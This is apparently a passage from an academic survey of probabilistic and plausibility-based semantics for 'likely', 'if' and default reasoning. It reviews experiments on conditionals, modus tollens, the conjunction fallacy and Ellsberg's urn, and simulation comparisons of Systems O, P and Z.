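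Kratzer's framework predicts that all these comparisons treat "or" in the same way. Lassiter instead uses probability for "likely" and expected value for "ought". Probabilities of exclusive events add, while the expected value of "writing or visiting" is a weighted average of the two values and so cannot exceed the higher one. A defender of plausibility orderings could use one-to-one lifting for "likely" and best-case lifting for "ought", but Marushak notes that the lifting would then have to vary with the type of modality. That would lose some of the unity that made Kratzer's framework attractive.

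*Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure* (2010) bases a second argument on words such as "completely". We can say "completely flat" but not "completely tall", apparently because flatness has a maximum and height does not. Lassiter argues that "possible", "probable", "likely" and "certain" share one scale with a lowest and a highest point, as probability has 0 and 1. Other linguists dispute the details. Even if Lassiter is right, the scale need not be numerical, since any ranking of events from impossible to certain has both endpoints.

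Sentences such as "there is a 70% chance of rain" are better evidence for numbers, because an ordering of worlds gives no obvious meaning to "70%". Herbstritt and Franke, in *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty*, find the arguments for a quantitative semantics convincing. But the fact that some sentences need numbers does not show that "more likely than" also involves them.

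### Whether intuitions require numbers

Holliday and Icard reply that the sixteen patterns do not select probability. Any ranking that satisfies de Finetti's axioms gets all of them right, even if no probability measure agrees with it. To find evidence for probability itself, we need a set of comparisons that satisfies those axioms and that speakers nevertheless recognise as inconsistent. The simplest example is a version of the five-state counterexample to de Finetti's conjecture, which Holliday and Icard put in terms of the World Cup:

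- Argentina or England is more likely to win than China or Denmark.
- Brazil or China is more likely to win than Argentina or Denmark.
- Denmark is more likely to win than Argentina or China.
- Argentina, China or Denmark is more likely to win than Brazil or England.

Holliday and Icard doubt that English speakers have strong intuitions about such a list, and the longer cancellation axioms would require even more complicated examples. They say that complicated tautologies in propositional logic follow from simple principles that people accept, whereas the cancellation axioms do not seem to follow from anything simpler.

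The polarization rule weakens this contrast, because its coin tosses let us derive the contradiction in easy steps. A speaker who accepts the four claims could therefore see that they conflict. It is less clear that the meaning of "more likely" already rules out the four claims together, since the derivation adds a coin that they do not mention.

Holliday and Icard also respond to the argument that the semantics should follow the best theory of rational belief, whatever speakers notice. They say linguists don't usually work this way. For example, a short formula with only past and future tenses distinguishes a continuous timeline from one with gaps, but nobody takes that formula to be part of the meaning of "will" and "was". Their point seems right about English, but it leaves open how people ought to reason.

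### How people understand "if"

Psychologists have tested the claim that confidence in "if a, then x" equals the probability of x given a. In an experiment Pfeifer reports in *The new psychology of reasoning*, twenty Cambridge students saw pictures of a die's six sides, often with some sides covered. They judged how sure they could be of sentences such as "If the side facing up shows black, then the side shows a circle". If a die has one black circle, one black square, two white sides and two covered sides, the probability of a circle given black lies between 1/4 and 3/4, depending on what the covered sides show. The probability of "black and a circle" lies between 1/6 and 3/6, and that of "not black, or a circle" between 3/6 and 5/6.

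The students gave 340 answers over 17 tasks, of which 65.6% matched the conditional probability, 5.6% matched "and", and 0.3% matched "not a, or x". The share that matched the conditional probability rose from 38.3% in the first three tasks to 83.3% in the last three. The sample was small, but similar dice experiments had found the same shift.

These results are strong evidence against reading "if a, then x" as "not a, or x". They are weaker evidence about default conditionals, because a person can judge conditional probabilities correctly and still accept "if a, then normally x" only when x holds in the most plausible states where a is true.

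### Reasoning from uncertain premises

In four experiments reported in 2005, Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter tested System P's AND, OR and left equivalence rules by comparing people's judgements with the probability bounds that follow from the premises. The judgements agreed fairly well with the bounds, which supports the rules as Adams understood them, where a conclusion may be somewhat less certain than its premises. Under a plausibility ordering, accepting the premises of AND simply means accepting its conclusion, so the rule sets no such bounds.

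Cruz de Echeverria Loebell (2018), in *On the role of deduction in reasoning from uncertain premises*, tested 23 forms of inference in ten experiments. The experiments examined, among other things, whether people's probability judgments were coherent, meaning consistent with the laws of probability, and whether they respected Adams's bound, under which a conclusion's uncertainty is no greater than the sum of its premises' uncertainties.

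Modus ponens, the inference of x from a and "if a, then x", illustrates what coherence requires. If rain has probability 0.8 and Fireball wins with probability 0.9 given rain, then Fireball's chance of winning must lie between 0.72 and 0.92. The lower bound applies if Fireball never wins in dry weather, and the upper bound if it always does. Someone who answers at random would give a coherent answer a fifth of the time. If both premises had probability 0.5, the range would run from 0.25 to 0.75, and half of all random answers would be coherent. Some of the experiments therefore made random answers equally likely to be coherent across inferences.

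Six experiments included both modus ponens and modus tollens, the inference from "if a, then x" and not-x to not-a. Answers to modus ponens were coherent more often than chance in all six. Answers to modus tollens were too, with exceptions in two experiments. In one of these, participants had to assume that the premises were true and decide whether the conclusion must be true. Performance fell to chance, although it had been better with the same materials when the instructions asked for probabilities.

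People did worse on two inferences that are invalid in classical logic. Their answers were coherent more often than expected by chance in only one of five experiments on inferring a from "if a, then x" and x, and in two of six on inferring not-x from "if a, then x" and not-a. The participants may have read "if" as "if and only if", which would make many of their answers coherent.

Cruz de Echeverria Loebell concludes that people follow the constraints of coherence and of Adams's bound, and that reasoning from certain premises is not qualitatively different from reasoning from uncertain ones. This suggests that people treat certainty as the end of a scale of confidence, which fits poorly with the idea that they use one logic for accepted beliefs and another for degrees of belief. It does not count against System P, whose rules are exactly the ones that Adams's bound makes valid. People's answers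 can also be coherent more often than chance and still be incoherent quite often.

### When a premise is news

van Rooij and Mirabile (2022), in *Dynamic probabilistic entailment*, tested a prediction of Adams's theory that looks odd. The theory rejects contraposition, the step from "if a, then x" to "if not-x, then not-a", but accepts modus tollens, which seems to rest on the same reasoning.

In one example, Lucy has a job interview at a bank. Her mother believes that if Lucy does well, the bank will hire her. Should her mother also believe that if the bank does not hire Lucy, Lucy did badly? If she then learns that the bank turned Lucy down, should she conclude that Lucy did badly? Lucy may have done well but lost out to better applicants.

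After exclusions, 159 people took part. Of these, 82 judged examples of contraposition and modus tollens, and the other 77 judged two inferences about chains of conditionals. The first inference goes from "if a, then b" and "if b, then c" to "if a, then c". The second adds the news that a is true and concludes c. Each person read three stories and answered "yes", "no" or "I do not know" about the conditional conclusion, then answered again after the news. The researchers counted "I do not know" as a rejection, and it made up at most 10% of the answers.

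Between 70% and 87% of participants rejected each type of argument, and they rejected the versions with news about as often as those without. Van Rooij and Mirabile infer that all four inferences are invalid. They propose a new standard, under which a conclusion follows from a piece of news when the earlier beliefs imply the conditional "if the news is true, then the conclusion is true". Under this standard, modus tollens fails whenever contraposition does.

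A reviewer objected that people may reject modus tollens because they stop believing one of its premises. An example shows why this is plausible. Suppose Lucy's mother thinks there is a 0.9 probability that Lucy will do well and a 0.9 probability that the bank will hire her if she does, and is sure that it won't hire her if she does badly. The probability of a rejection is then 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19. After a rejection, the probability that Lucy did badly is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, but the probability that the bank hired her if she did well has dropped to 0. The two premises, that the bank hired her if she did well and that it rejected her, are never probable at the same time, so Adams's guarantee does not apply and the example does not refute it.

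Van Rooij and Mirabile reply that invalidity is the simplest explanation. They agree that asking how confident people were in the premises after the news could help to decide between the explanations, but they did not ask. The order of the tasks is also a problem, because participants had to look for a counterexample to each conditional argument just before they judged the version with news, which may have encouraged them to reject it.

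The experiment doesn't favour either family of logics. Van Rooij and Mirabile point out that plausibility orderings give the same results as Adams's theory on these inferences, and that their new standard works equally well with orderings.

### Conjunctions that seem likelier than their parts

In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a woman who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Most participants judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This judgment, known as the conjunction fallacy, violates the principle that a sentence is at least as likely as anything that entails it. That principle holds under every interpretation considered so far.

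In *Naive Probability*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014) asked people about real possibilities, such as whether the music industry would accept a more relaxed copyright law within ten years. They propose that people intuitively combine conflicting evidence by averaging it. If snow seems 70% likely and frost 30%, "snow and frost" gets about 50%, which is more than frost alone. In three experiments, people's estimates violated probability theory in the ways this account predicts, for "and", "or" and conditional probabilities.

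People can make incoherent probability judgements without committing the conjunction fallacy. If someone assigns 0.7 to snow, 0.7 to frost and 0.3 to "snow and frost", then "snow or frost" would need a probability of 1.1.

Judging "B or C" by averaging the likelihoods of B and C satisfies the union principle. If B and C are each no likelier than A, their average likelihood is no higher than A's. But averaging also makes "A or B" less likely than A whenever B is less likely than A, so it does not support best-case lifting either. People can't always be averaging, since nobody thinks that "heads or tails" has a probability of one half. When the possibilities are few and easy to list, people can count them instead.

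Holliday and Icard observe that if such judgements determined what "likely" means, there would be almost no logic left to describe. Most theorists therefore treat the fallacy as an error in applying the word, which is reasonable because people can usually see the mistake once someone points it out. A theory of what "likely" means may then have to differ from a theory of how people estimate likelihood.

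### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they always bet on what they think more likely, adding yellow to both sides reverses their likelihood ranking, which quasi-additivity forbids.

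Best-case lifting cannot explain the reversal either, because adding a shared state can turn a strict comparison into a tie but cannot reverse it. If every black state has a red state at least as plausible, then every state in "black or yellow" has a state at least as plausible in "red or yellow".

A set of probability measures can explain the choices without giving up quasi-additivity. Red has a probability of 1/3 on every measure, while black ranges from 0 to 2/3. "Black or yellow" always has 2/3, and "red or yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1. The set therefore doesn't rank red against black, or "black or yellow" against "red or yellow". Someone who chooses between unranked bets by comparing their lowest probabilities prefers red (1/3 against 0) and "black or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3). On this explanation, the choices reflect caution about unknown chances, so they are evidence against comparability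 rather than quasi-additivity. But they don't prove that people have sets of measures in mind, because a person with a single measure might also pay extra to avoid unknown odds.

### Safe and risky conclusions

Experiments on people do not settle which rules serve a reasoner best. Thorn and Schurz (2013), in *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems*, used computer simulations to compare four systems. System O and System P draw only conclusions whose probability they can guarantee, but neither allows the step from "birds normally fly" to "male birds normally fly". The other two systems take more risks:

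- System Z, which Judea Pearl developed, uses the ordering that makes every state as normal as the given conditionals allow. It therefore assumes that extra information, such as a bird's sex, is irrelevant unless the given conditionals indicate otherwise.
- Quasi-classical reasoning treats "if a, then normally x" as "not a, or x" and applies ordinary logic. Given that birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly, it concludes that penguins do anything you like, because the three statements together imply that there are no penguins.

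Each simulation assigned random probabilities to 16 states and gave the systems between one and four true conditionals with a probability above some minimum. The systems then derived further conditionals, each with a lower bound on its probability. System O set this bound at the lowest probability among its premises, and the others set it at 1 minus the total uncertainty of the premises. Only O and P can guarantee these bounds. Thorn and Schurz ran a thousand simulations for each combination of settings.

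The score for each conclusion was its value to a gambler. The gambler is offered a bet that pays $1 if the conclusion is true, at a random price between $0 and $1, and buys it if the price is below the stated bound. The bet is called off if the condition is false. If the true probability is p and the bound is r, the average gain is pr − r²/2, multiplied by the probability of the condition. The gain is highest when r equals p and becomes a loss when r is more than twice p.

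System Z and quasi-classical reasoning scored considerably higher than O and P in every setting. Quasi-classical reasoning sometimes had the highest total score when the premises could have fairly low probabilities. But the conclusions it added to System Z's scored lower on average than guesses that ignored the premises and gave every conditional a probability of one half, whereas the conclusions that Z added to P's scored higher than such guesses. In an earlier study with two stricter scoring rules, quasi-classical reasoning's extra conclusions lost points in every setting. Thorn and Schurz conclude that any system better than Z is probably only slightly stronger.

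Random probabilities are a demanding test for System Z because nothing in them favours its assumption of irrelevance. The test is also narrow, because the conditionals were built only from simple sentences, their negations and conjunctions of these. The simulations also suggest that the choice between Systems O and P can matter less than their logical differences imply. In a thousand simulations with four premises of probability 0.9999 or more, System P yielded only one conclusion that System O did not.
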